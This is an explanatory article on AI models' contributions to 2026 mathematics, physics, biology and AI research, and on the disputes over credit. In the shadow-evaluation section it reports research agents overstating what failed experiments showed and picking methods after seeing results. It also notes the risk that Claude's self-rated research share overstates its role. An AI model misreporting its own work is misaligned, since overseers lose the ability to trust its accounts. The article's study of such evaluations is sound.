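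Whether the drafts could have entered training depends partly on the type of account the pair used. By default, OpenAI trains on content from personal ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless the user opts out, but not on content from business accounts, according to Clubic's *OpenAI accusé d’avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme*. The pair had their Euler proof by August 15, and OpenAI says it had been training its new model since August 28, a statement that Buckmaster publicly questioned in a post reproduced in eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026). These dates make it possible that the model learned from the drafts, but they aren't evidence that it did.

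Comparing the proofs doesn't show where the ideas came from. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Euler proof used completely different means from the pair's, while its Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method. OpenAI maintains that the proofs differ significantly. Both can be true if the proofs share an overall strategy but differ in the details. An innocent explanation for a shared strategy is that the agents could have read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work, which was public, in their stored copy of the internet. But the method would also be similar if staff had steered the agents towards the force because of a rumor, or if the model had absorbed the pair's drafts.

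The agents' logs could help separate these explanations, because they should record when each group first considered an outside force and what prompted it. They would not show what the model had learned in training. For that, outsiders would need to know which accounts the pair used and whether OpenAI had trained the model on data from them, which TNW also lists among the facts that could resolve the dispute. A better test would be to train a comparable model without any usage data from the period and give it the same problem, though this would be expensive.

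The second quarrel was about authorship. OpenAI had offered to let Buckmaster write up its Navier–Stokes proof. Buckmaster says Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Bubeck says he never tried to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work, but thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's. Bubeck has apologized for asking Buckmaster why he would ruin his career by going public. No independent body has examined these private conversations. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result of their own on November 20.

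Even on OpenAI's version of events, human work contributed to its success by giving it a reason to look for the proof, though the agents may then have found the whole proof unaided. Willison compares this to computer security, where merely hearing that a program has an unpatched flaw can now be enough for someone to set agents looking for it. Similarly, a rumor that someone has solved a problem is a sign that it may be solvable with current methods, which makes spending millions of dollars on it much more attractive.

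Some mathematicians have responded by keeping their work away from the models. Alessandro Masullo spent almost 12 years on a separate approach to the Riemann hypothesis and avoided AI, partly because a model might reuse his ideas without credit, according to his former doctoral adviser, Brian Conrad of Stanford (New York Times, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*). Publicity can also omit credit even when the paper is careful to give it. One of OpenAI's August results concerned soficity, the question of whether every infinite group can be approximated by finite ones in a certain sense. The mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that the authors had tried to attribute ideas correctly, but that the initial press release seemed to ignore two recent papers that had made crucial progress.

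### Alpöge and Claude

There is no comparable dispute about the Riemann proof, but the only detailed account of the collaboration is Alpöge's. In the letter that thezvi quotes, he says he set the overall direction, including the plan to combine two ideas from a toy version of the problem. He doesn't say who first had those two ideas.

In the letter, Alpöge does not credit any one contributor with the next step, linking theta lifts into a chain. He writes that the ideas in the toy version "led us" to it. Hindustan Times credits the chain to Alpöge and its length to Claude, but his wording does not support so clear a division. The length is the only contribution he describes in detail as Claude's own. He also asks, "what else could it be?", so the choice may seem natural once someone has thought of the chain. But it was one of dozens of contributions, so it is not enough to judge Claude's share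 by.

Alpöge had wanted to solve the problem since he was a student and had spent years learning the relevant number theory. Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared Alpöge and the model to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". That seems a reasonable description of the early stages, although by Alpöge's account much of the direction came from the model by the end. He has not published his prompts or how much computation he used, so nobody else can check how far he guided the model. A result from OpenAI's October release also contributed to the approach, since his timeline starts with it.

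Other people have been left to explain the proof. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Terence Tao said that mathematicians had "learned almost nothing mathematically" from it so far and compared the method to strip mining, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team has already cut the 17 million lines of code to about 76,000. This should make it easier to find the ideas that matter, and perhaps to see which were new.

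### One prompt for each October result

OpenAI's October release looks more autonomous, because nearly every result reportedly came from a single agent and a single prompt. That rules out the repeated steering of the Navier–Stokes run. It is much weaker evidence about who supplied the ideas, because a prompt can suggest a method as well as state the problem, as the hint for Problem 6 did, and OpenAI has not published the prompts. The description "a single prompt" has also been misleading before. Scientific American's first report on Navier–Stokes said that OpenAI had finished the work with a single prompt, but the company's own account describes several rounds of prompts.

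Some mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the October questions itself. If so, it did a part of the research that people did for the other results. The October results would also be harder to judge, because a model that picks its own questions can pick ones it is likely to answer, and a question may be open only because nobody thought it worth asking. The prompts would show which questions came from people.

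The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which OpenAI's model proved for the release, is a weaker relative of the full Riemann hypothesis. It was certainly worth asking about, since Jonathan Keating of Oxford had never expected to see it proved in his lifetime. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, he says the proof uses many things that people had "toyed with" but hadn't had the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. So people supplied the individual ideas, and the model apparently found how to combine them. Keating's first impression of Alpöge and Claude's proof was that it was much less familiar.

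### Can models find questions worth asking?

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) reported the first large blind test of research ideas, in natural language processing. The team recruited more than 100 researchers. Forty-nine of them each wrote a project proposal on one of seven topics, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. The team put all the proposals into a uniform style so that style wouldn't reveal their source. Seventy-nine reviewers then scored them without knowing who or what had written them.

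The reviewers gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. They considered the model's ideas slightly less feasible. Most of the researchers had come up with their idea specifically for the study, so the model was not compared against their best work. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the model generated on a topic were distinct.

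In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers tested what happened when people carried out the ideas. They randomly assigned proposals to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers blind. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, excitement and effectiveness. The model's ideas lost their original lead, and on many measures the human ideas scored slightly higher. Reviewers in the first study apparently could not see weaknesses that became obvious once someone ran the experiments.

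Some of the ideas that seem new may have been borrowed. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 research documents written by language models. The experts judged that 12 of the documents (24%) either paraphrased the method of an existing paper or borrowed heavily from one, without acknowledgement. Automated plagiarism detectors were not good at catching this. Reviewers who are only asked how new an idea seems will often miss it too, because nobody knows the whole literature.

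These studies show that ratings of proposals are a poor measure of research taste, the ability to tell which questions are worth the effort. They are much weaker evidence about current models, which are far more capable than those of 2024. They also concern a field where a project takes weeks of experiments, whereas a mathematical question can sometimes be tested in an afternoon.

Claude's partial result about the zeta function, a by-product of its failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026, suggests that newer models have some of this ability. According to Anthropic, Claude had subagents (copies of itself working on parts of the task) review the proofs, look for counterexamples and prove the result again from scratch, and it downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had found it before. Claude then offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check the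 result. Nobody had asked for this theorem, so Claude had to recognize that it was worth keeping. But people had chosen the subject, and almost any new fact about the zeros of the zeta function would interest number theorists.

Choosing a subject is harder when there is no famous problem to work on. The First Proof organizers pointed out that much of research is working out what question to ask, and their test left that part out because it supplied the questions. In the gluon project, people had to tell the model that the special case was worth investigating. The Millennium problems and the Erdős list also reflect what generations of mathematicians found interesting, so a model that works through them relies on human taste even when it finds the whole proof on its own.

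## Do models make discoveries where no proof checker exists?

Lean can quickly check whether a model's proof is valid, but a protein proposed by a model has to be made and tested, which takes weeks and costs money every time. The results are also harder to interpret. A failed experiment may mean that the hypothesis was wrong or that a sample was contaminated, and a success may be a fluke. Models can produce thousands of plausible hypotheses, so an untested one is worth little.

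According to Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026), biology is hard to turn into scored problems partly because there are often several defensible ways to answer the same question, so researchers can disagree even when the data already exist.

Theoretical physics is the science closest to mathematics because theorists can often check a result by calculation, without an experiment.

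### A formula for gluons

The gluon formula of February 2026 is a result of this kind. Each gluon has a helicity, plus or minus, depending on whether it spins along or against its direction of motion. The number of terms in a standard calculation grows roughly like $n!$ for $n$ gluons, which is about 3.6 million for ten. But when exactly two of the gluons have minus helicity, the terms combine into a single-term formula, which Parke and Taylor found in 1986. Many amplitude specialists have looked for similar simplifications since.

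Physicists had assumed that amplitudes with only one minus gluon are zero. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) explains the standard argument for this and where it fails. An amplitude contains one polarization vector for each of the $n$ gluons, and each vector has to be multiplied by either another polarization vector or a momentum. One can choose the vectors so that all their products with one another are zero. Each vector must then be multiplied by a momentum, but the calculation supplies at most $n-2$ momenta, so every term vanishes.

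The argument fails when the gluons are "half-collinear", because choosing the vectors in this way would require dividing by zero. A gluon's momentum is the product of two mathematical objects called spinors. In the half-collinear case, the first spinors of all the gluons point the same way, while the second spinors can differ. In ordinary spacetime the two spinors are not independent, so this can happen only if the momenta are complex numbers or if space and time have two dimensions each. Therefore, no collider could test the result directly. Physicists use such unphysical amplitudes as tools for other calculations, but Guevara and colleagues say that the role of these ones is not yet understood.

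The physicists worked out the amplitudes for up to six gluons. Apart from standard factors, the result for four is

$$A_{1234}=\tfrac12\left(\mathrm{sg}_{23}\,\mathrm{sg}_{41}+\mathrm{sg}_{12}\,\mathrm{sg}_{34}\right)$$

where $\mathrm{sg}_{ij}$ is $+1$ or $-1$, depending on how the second spinors of gluons $i$ and $j$ are oriented relative to each other. The formula for five gluons has eight terms and the one for six has 32. The physicists had already tried giving the problem to an earlier version of ChatGPT, which "just fumbled", as Andrew Strominger of Harvard recalls in Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?*

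GPT-5.2 Pro found that the formulas become much simpler in one region, where a single incoming gluon decays into all the others. For four gluons, the amplitude becomes

$$A_{1234}=\tfrac14\left(\mathrm{sg}_{12}+\mathrm{sg}_{23}\right)\left(\mathrm{sg}_{34}+\mathrm{sg}_{41}\right)$$

The amplitudes for five and six gluons have the same form, with one more bracket for each extra gluon. The model then conjectured a formula for any number:

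$$A_{1\cdots n}=\frac{1}{2^{n-2}}\prod_{m=2}^{n-1}\left(\mathrm{sg}_{m,m+1}+\mathrm{sg}_{1,2\cdots m}\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{sg}_{1,2\cdots m}$ compares gluon 1 with gluons 2 to $m$ taken together. Each bracket adds two signs, so half its value is $-1$, $0$ or $1$, and the whole amplitude also takes one of these values. For six gluons, four brackets replace the 32 terms. The amplitude is zero if the two signs in any bracket are opposite.

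The proof that OpenAI's internal model found in its 12-hour run starts from a recursion, a rule that builds each amplitude from smaller pieces. The rule adds up every way of splitting an ordered list of gluons into consecutive blocks. For the six-gluon amplitude, the list has five gluons and there are 16 ways to split it. In the decay region, every block with more than one gluon contributes zero, so only the split into single gluons is left. A few lines of algebra turn that term into the conjectured formula.

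The physicists spent a week checking the solution by hand and writing the paper. They confirmed that the formula satisfies the recursion and several conditions that any such amplitude must meet. One is Weinberg's soft theorem, which describes how an amplitude must behave as the energy of one gluon shrinks to zero. These conditions are a demanding test because it isn't obvious from the formula that it meets them. The proof is also short enough for specialists to follow, so the result is well supported without Lean.

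### What the physicists didn't publish

It is much harder to tell how well the models did. 4gravitons' *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You’d Like*, a blog post by a physicist who once helped mentor Guevara, criticizes the paper and OpenAI's press release for omitting the prompts and the models' output. Physicists don't normally describe who did what in a paper, and the blogger doesn't think anyone was being deliberately vague. But OpenAI was promoting the paper as a demonstration of its technology, so how the team reached the formula was more interesting than the formula.

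The blogger went through the work step by step:

- Restricting the problem to one region was a good choice, but the prompt may have suggested it. The internal model reportedly received a more specific prompt than GPT-5.2 Pro.
- Simplifying the formulas within that region is something most students could manage with standard algebra software, perhaps after a couple of weeks. The model probably used such software too.
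- Guessing the general formula from the simplified ones is fairly easy.
- The proof begins unusually, with ideas from time-ordered perturbation theory, an old-fashioned method that none of the authors was known for using regularly.

The blogger compared the 12-hour run to what an unusually bright student might contribute in a project of several months. A student who had thought of time-ordered perturbation theory would have shown initiative by learning from people other than their supervisor. The same idea is less impressive from a language model, which has read about the whole field, though it may be just as useful to physicists who know only their own specialty.

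Alex Lupsasca, who co-wrote the paper and works for OpenAI, had a similar experience before he joined the company. He was stuck on an equation for the magnetic fields around pulsars, and a model solved it in 11 minutes using an identity from an obscure Norwegian journal of the 1950s, according to the Harvard Gazette. The model got the hard part right but made a typo in the answer.

The claim that physicists had been wrong for decades also needs qualifying. In a comment on the blog post, Vasily Sotnikov wrote that the formula was new and should interest specialists, but that people who work with such amplitudes should hardly be surprised that they can be nonzero for complex momenta. The three-gluon amplitude was already a known example. The blogger replied that few people had probably thought it through, which was reason enough for a paper. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity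 and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (August 2026) still derives the standard result that these amplitudes vanish for more than three particles, and treats the half-collinear case as an exception. That seems the right way to describe the result the models helped to work out.

*Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero*, a follow-up from March 2026, extends the idea to gravitons, the hypothetical particles that carry gravity. For this paper, Lupsasca posted the chat transcript, so outsiders can see much more of what the model contributed.

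### Proteins that a laboratory can test

Biologists can measure whether a new protein binds to a target, though they can't check it with a recursion formula. A binder is a small protein that attaches tightly to a particular target, usually another protein, and many modern drugs work this way. Each new design is a hypothesis that a particular chain of amino acids will fold into a shape that binds the target.

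In August 2026, Anthropic published the results of a trial in which two of its models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, designed protein binders for 15 targets. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says that people did little beyond writing the initial prompt, which the company links to. The models worked in Claude Science, Anthropic's software for researchers. Two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested the proteins.

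More than 20% of the protein binders Claude designed worked, compared with the 10 to 15% Anthropic calls typical for the field, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts*. The rate ranged from 0% to 90% across targets. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports that at least one design worked for 14 of the 15 targets. Anthropic also says some of the best designs bound several times more tightly than any previously published binder for the same target.

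This is good evidence that the models can produce working designs, because outside firms measured whether the proteins bound, and a persuasive explanation could not affect the result. Anthropic also reported the failures, unlike OpenAI in its early announcements about Erdős problems. But the 10 to 15% figure is only a rough comparison, since other teams' success rates depend on which targets they choose and how they test them. A fairer comparison would give human designers the same targets and have the same laboratory test both sets of proteins.

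Most of the targets were also common benchmarks. This let Anthropic compare its results with published ones, but it means the models may have learned from earlier binders for the same targets. The company therefore included two less familiar targets, 15-PGDH and GDF-8.

In the approach Adaptyv Bio describes in its account of the trial, a general model interprets the goal and plans the work, specialist programs design proteins and predict their structures, and a laboratory measures the results. The general model therefore doesn't have to work out a protein's shape by reasoning in words, and some of the credit for a successful binder belongs to the specialist programs. Anthropic expects that expert protein designers would get even better results by guiding Claude as it worked, which suggests that the models don't yet have all the experts' judgement.

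A protein engineer used to need months to design a binder for one target. The models make design much faster, but making and testing the proteins still takes weeks, and a model can't learn from the results until that work is done. Adaptyv Bio hopes to speed up the whole process by connecting models directly to automated laboratories, so that a model could learn from each round of results and design the next. The company sells laboratory tests, so it would benefit from this change.

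A successful binder is only a first step towards a drug. The test shows that the protein attaches to its target, but a drug must also reach that target inside a patient and work without serious side effects.

### A pattern in the DNA of viruses

In the binder project, Anthropic decided what the models should make, and the laboratory test defined success. In another project, the company asked its agents to look for something interesting and let them decide what counted as interesting. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 23, 2026) says Claude made the discovery autonomously, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

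Anthropic's scientists told Claude to search public databases of DNA sequences for interesting reverse transcriptases that nobody had described. These enzymes copy RNA into DNA, the reverse of the usual direction, and bacteria use some of them to defend themselves against viruses. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours and found more than 200,000. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that the agents picked about 3,500 candidates for closer analysis and narrowed those to the 20 most promising. An expert would need weeks or months to do this. The agents used about 210 million tokens, or about 220,000 each, whereas the average agent in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run wrote 13 million.

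One agent noticed a short DNA sequence repeating at regular intervals beside the gene for one of these enzymes. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, compared the arrangement with known systems, and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. It then filed a report for human review.

Anthropic calls the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase. It occurs mainly in viruses that infect bacteria and has three parts: the enzyme, a neighboring gene for a protein of unknown function, and the row of repeats. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* explains that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. Anthropic believes the new finding is that the repeats and the second protein belong to the same system.

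The repeats attracted attention because they resemble those in CRISPR, a bacterial defense system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, the cell copies a row of repeats and the sequences between them into short pieces of RNA, which guide an enzyme to matching DNA. If ART works similarly, the cell should also copy ART's repeats into short RNAs. Anthropic's scientists looked for these in the laboratory and found them.

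That experiment shows that the cell uses the repeats for something, which makes it less likely that the agent picked out a meaningless pattern. It doesn't show what the RNAs do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the UN Security Council that the finding was preliminary but might be a new gene-editing mechanism (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*). Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results "very interesting" but said they don't demonstrate gene editing (Scripps News, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). Feng Zhang of MIT, a CRISPR pioneer, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released.

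CRISPR was at first known only as an unexplained row of repeats in bacterial DNA. Scientists had to discover what it did, then learn how to use it. At best, ART is at the start of that process. The paper hasn't been peer-reviewed, and Gustavo Sudre of King's College London warns that turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge is most of the work.

### Had someone already found it?

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre said ART was "essentially the same finding" as one in his unpublished doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen. His group had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic disputes his account. His private Claude account contained drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems.

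Mestre told CNN he couldn't show that Anthropic had deliberately taken his work, and he wasn't claiming it had. He sees two possible explanations. Information about his research may have reached the model through training, or Anthropic's scientists may have used more prior knowledge and given more direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. He thinks the second is more plausible.

This resembles Buckmaster's complaint about the Euler equations, but here the similarity between the two findings is weaker evidence of where the idea came from. Two mathematicians can prove the same theorem in different ways, so a shared method may be a clue to its origin. The ART repeats, however, are in public databases, where anyone who searched carefully in the right place would find the same pattern, so two groups could easily have found ART without any contact. Amodei himself said that a team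 at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system, which suggests that several groups were searching in the same area.

Even so, if Mestre's account is correct, people had already made the discovery, although it was new to the published record, the only record the agent could search. The dates on his drafts could confirm this, but finding out whether the drafts had influenced Claude would take information about the model's training data.

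His second explanation is easier to test, because Anthropic could publish the instructions it gave and the reports on the other 19 candidates. These would show whether the scientists hinted at repeats or chose ART themselves. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that its lead author used to work with Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. People with that background would know a reverse transcriptase beside a row of repeats was worth a closer look. They also knew that this family of enzymes was a promising place to search, and that was a valuable hint even if they gave no other.

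Finkelstein thinks that AI excels at finding rare results among many possibilities, partly because it can follow many dead ends without getting tired or bored. Sudre was more impressed by the agents' autonomy, because they had to judge for themselves what was interesting instead of analyzing a dataset in a prescribed way. Both descriptions fit. The agent noticed that something obscure resembled something famous, and the search was what Boden calls exploration, within a space that people had chosen.

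Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* notes that people also did all the laboratory work. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London says that robots are still far from doing the fiddly, one-off experiments that a good student does almost instinctively. Until they can, biologists will have to choose which of the models' many suggestions to test in the laboratory.

### AI research with and without a score

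Agents can do machine learning research without a laboratory. They can write the code, train a model and measure the result themselves, so they get feedback much faster than in biology, though how clear that feedback is depends on the question.

Some questions come with a score, so an agent can try an idea, keep it if the score improves, and repeat. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the goal is to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible, and Prime Intellect reported in 2026 that agents had beaten its human baseline. In a 2026 AI safety project by Wen and colleagues, parallel agents looked for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. They did better than the people they were compared with, though the comparison was limited.

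Most research papers can't be scored automatically, so some developers have submitted machine-written papers to conferences for peer review. One of three papers by AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold for a 2025 workshop. Such successes are hard to interpret. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

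Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried a different test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the answers couldn't be looked up, and gave each question to an agent. The researchers who wrote the papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agents' work as if they were refereeing it.

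The first question was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The second was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike its usual inputs. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for the model's computation, further credit for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers had helped set these budgets to be sufficient.

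The agents handled the engineering very well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People had to fix only one technical problem, a bug in the software that ran the agents. This surprised the team, since nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

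Both papers were nevertheless clear rejections. On a scale of 1 to 6, the referees gave the paper on personas a 2 and the one on tables a 1.

### Why the researchers rejected the papers

In the paper on tables, the original researchers wanted a detector that would warn of unfamiliar data. The agent tried six measures based on the model's internal activity, and none worked well. It concluded that looking inside the model offers no advantage. But six failed attempts don't show that a seventh would fail, and Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap". A proof checker would have rejected this kind of inference, because failing to find a proof doesn't prove that a statement is false, but without one the agent could report a failed search as a discovery.

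The agent working on personas similarly gave up too early. It had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. After some promising results with the first, it dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. It also abandoned its most ambitious claim because one early experiment showed no effect. David Africa, who reviewed its paper, found the experiments "bizarre" and thought the agent had made choices after seeing the results.

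In both runs, the agents' initial ideas resembled the researchers' own. The agents tested the most ambitious idea first, using a small or artificial dataset, and rejected it when the test failed. They did the same with the next idea, and so always ended up with the least interesting one. A human researcher would be more likely to suspect that the test was too weak.

More money wouldn't have helped, because neither agent spent half of its $3,000. Criticism didn't help much either. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, and over 15 rounds of revision their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that the human referees later found, including the hand-picked data. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing a better experiment. They also gave too much weight to the one outside reviewing tool that rated their early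 drafts favorably.

These results suggest that models may already be better at criticizing research than at doing it. If AI reviewers could reliably recognize good research, developers could use their verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning, much as they use Lean for proofs. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't show whether AI reviewers have this ability. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right both times.

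The team looked for signs that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments and found none. If anything, the agents gave up attractive claims too quickly. They also produced a few minor findings that interested the researchers. One was about emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers makes it behave badly in general. An agent found that training only on the style of such answers didn't have this effect.

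Two papers are a very small sample. The referees knew that a machine had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. These biases could have lowered the scores, but they don't explain why the conclusions didn't follow from the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software, and saw nearly all of the same failures, so the problem wasn't confined to one model. Developers have since released stronger models, so the results are best read as a description of mid-2026 agents. The team plans further tests.

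### How companies measure their own automation

The companies that build the models report more progress than this, but they measure other things. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's claim is compatible with the two rejected papers, because in a well-defined task someone else has already decided what would count as an answer.

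According to Anthropic, the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading, so the figure depends partly on Claude's assessment of its own role. An outside team could rate a sample of the same projects to check whether the models overstate Claude's role.

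A rapid rise in this share doesn't imply an equally rapid rise in the pace of research, and Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Even if the 26% were a share of research time and Claude did that part instantly, the other 74% would take as long as before, so research would be only about 35% faster. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to instantly do the work that now takes half of the time.

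## How much of human knowledge is in the text that models learn from?

The agents in the shadow evaluation were trained on a vast number of research papers and still did poor research. One possible reason is that papers report what researchers found and leave out most of how they worked. But predicting text can also teach a model things that nobody wrote down as a lesson.

### What prediction can teach

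During pretraining, a model works through a text and gives every possible next token a probability. The training procedure then scores those probabilities with the next-token loss:

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_T$ are the tokens of the text, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is one bit for a token the model gave a 50% probability, and about ten bits for a token it gave a 0.1% probability. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the average loss as small as possible.

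Nothing in the formula mentions truth or understanding, but some tokens are very hard to predict without the rule that produced them. Suppose a text contains this calculation:

$$46\times 23=46\times 20+46\times 3=920+138=1{,}058$$

If we treat the last number as one token for simplicity, a model that has learned only that a four-digit number belongs there must spread its probability over 9,000 candidates, for a loss of about 13 bits. A model that can add might give 1,058 a probability of 99%, for a loss of about 0.015 bits. Memorizing answers doesn't help much, because there are 810 billion pairs of six-digit numbers and almost none of their sums appear in any text. Learning to add reduces the loss on all of them.

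But any method that predicts well lowers the loss, even if it has little to do with the true rule. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to predict the orbits of planets, then tested whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, reports that the model produced a different law for each planetary system, all of them wrong. Unlike long sums, orbits offer an easy shortcut, because a planet follows nearly the same path again and again and a model can predict its next position without computing the force that moves it.

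That model was trained only on orbits, whereas a language model can reproduce Newton's law correctly because the law is in thousands of textbooks. This is no evidence that the language model could have found the law from the orbits, which is closer to what research requires.

### What the corpus leaves out

Failed attempts are probably the largest gap in the training text. A mathematician may try ten approaches over a year and publish only the one that worked, so models train on many finished proofs and few examples of someone deciding whether to persist with an idea. That may partly explain why the agents in the shadow evaluation gave up on their best ideas so early, although nobody has tested this.

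Some skills are hard to put into words. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded using written descriptions alone. They all needed contact with people who had already built one.

Other knowledge is missing because nobody has made the measurement. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), by a theoretical physicist, points out that there are already several sophisticated theories of quantum gravity, including string theory and loop quantum gravity, but no experimental evidence for choosing among them. A model can add another candidate, as happened in November 2026, when the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted an 83-page approach to quantum gravity developed with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible*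 (2026) reports that the theory reproduces the known formula for the entropy of black holes, and that reactions were mixed. Even if the calculations are right, reading cannot show that nature follows this theory rather than a rival.

Knowledge in specialist fields is in print, but there is little text to learn it from. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) attributes models' superficial grasp of advanced mathematics to this scarcity. Scarcity matters partly because training reduces a model's average prediction loss over the whole corpus. Suppose a field consists of 50 papers of 20,000 tokens each. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used for its Llama 3 models in 2024, those papers make up one token in 15 million. A model could predict them badly with almost no effect on its average loss.

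Google DeepMind addressed this by letting its agent Aletheia search the web for relevant papers while it works. This fills a gap only if somebody has written the paper and put it online. Developers also pay specialists to write down what they know. The physicist who wrote the Science 2.0 article has worked for leading AI companies through two contracting platforms, teaching models to reason through physics problems and judge proofs. Such work makes some unwritten skill available for training, but only as fast as people can put it into words.

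### Links that nobody had made

A corpus can also imply things its authors didn't know. In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, derived a medical hypothesis from two groups of papers that did not cite each other.

One group of papers was about Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold or stress makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up. These papers reported that patients often had unusually thick blood, platelets that clumped together easily and blood vessels that narrowed too readily. The other group reported that eating fish oil made blood thinner, platelets less likely to clump and blood vessels less likely to narrow. These effects are the opposite of the three problems, so fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome. Swanson found no sign that anyone had published this idea, and he called such cases "undiscovered public knowledge".

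The two groups of papers made the hypothesis reasonable but could not show that it was true. Fish oil might have thinned the blood too little to matter, for example. In 1989, a small double-blind trial found that fish oil helped people with the primary form of the condition tolerate cold for longer, but didn't help those whose symptoms came from another disease.

Swanson's link was a combination in Boden's terms, and it required no new facts. The hard part is finding the right two things to combine. A million papers form about 500 billion pairs, and no person can consider more than a tiny fraction of them.

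The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why models that had memorized so much human knowledge hadn't made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He thought even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two different things caused the same symptom and see a possible cure. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (February 2025) reported that he had received no good answers.

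One answer is that nobody had prompted the models to look for connections between papers. A model trained on two papers may never connect them, because it runs only when prompted, and a prompt usually concerns one subject. *AI Daydreaming*, an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, proposes running a model in the background on random pairs of ideas, with a second model to discard the worthless connections. Most of the computation would be wasted, which may be why companies that sell quick answers didn't do it.

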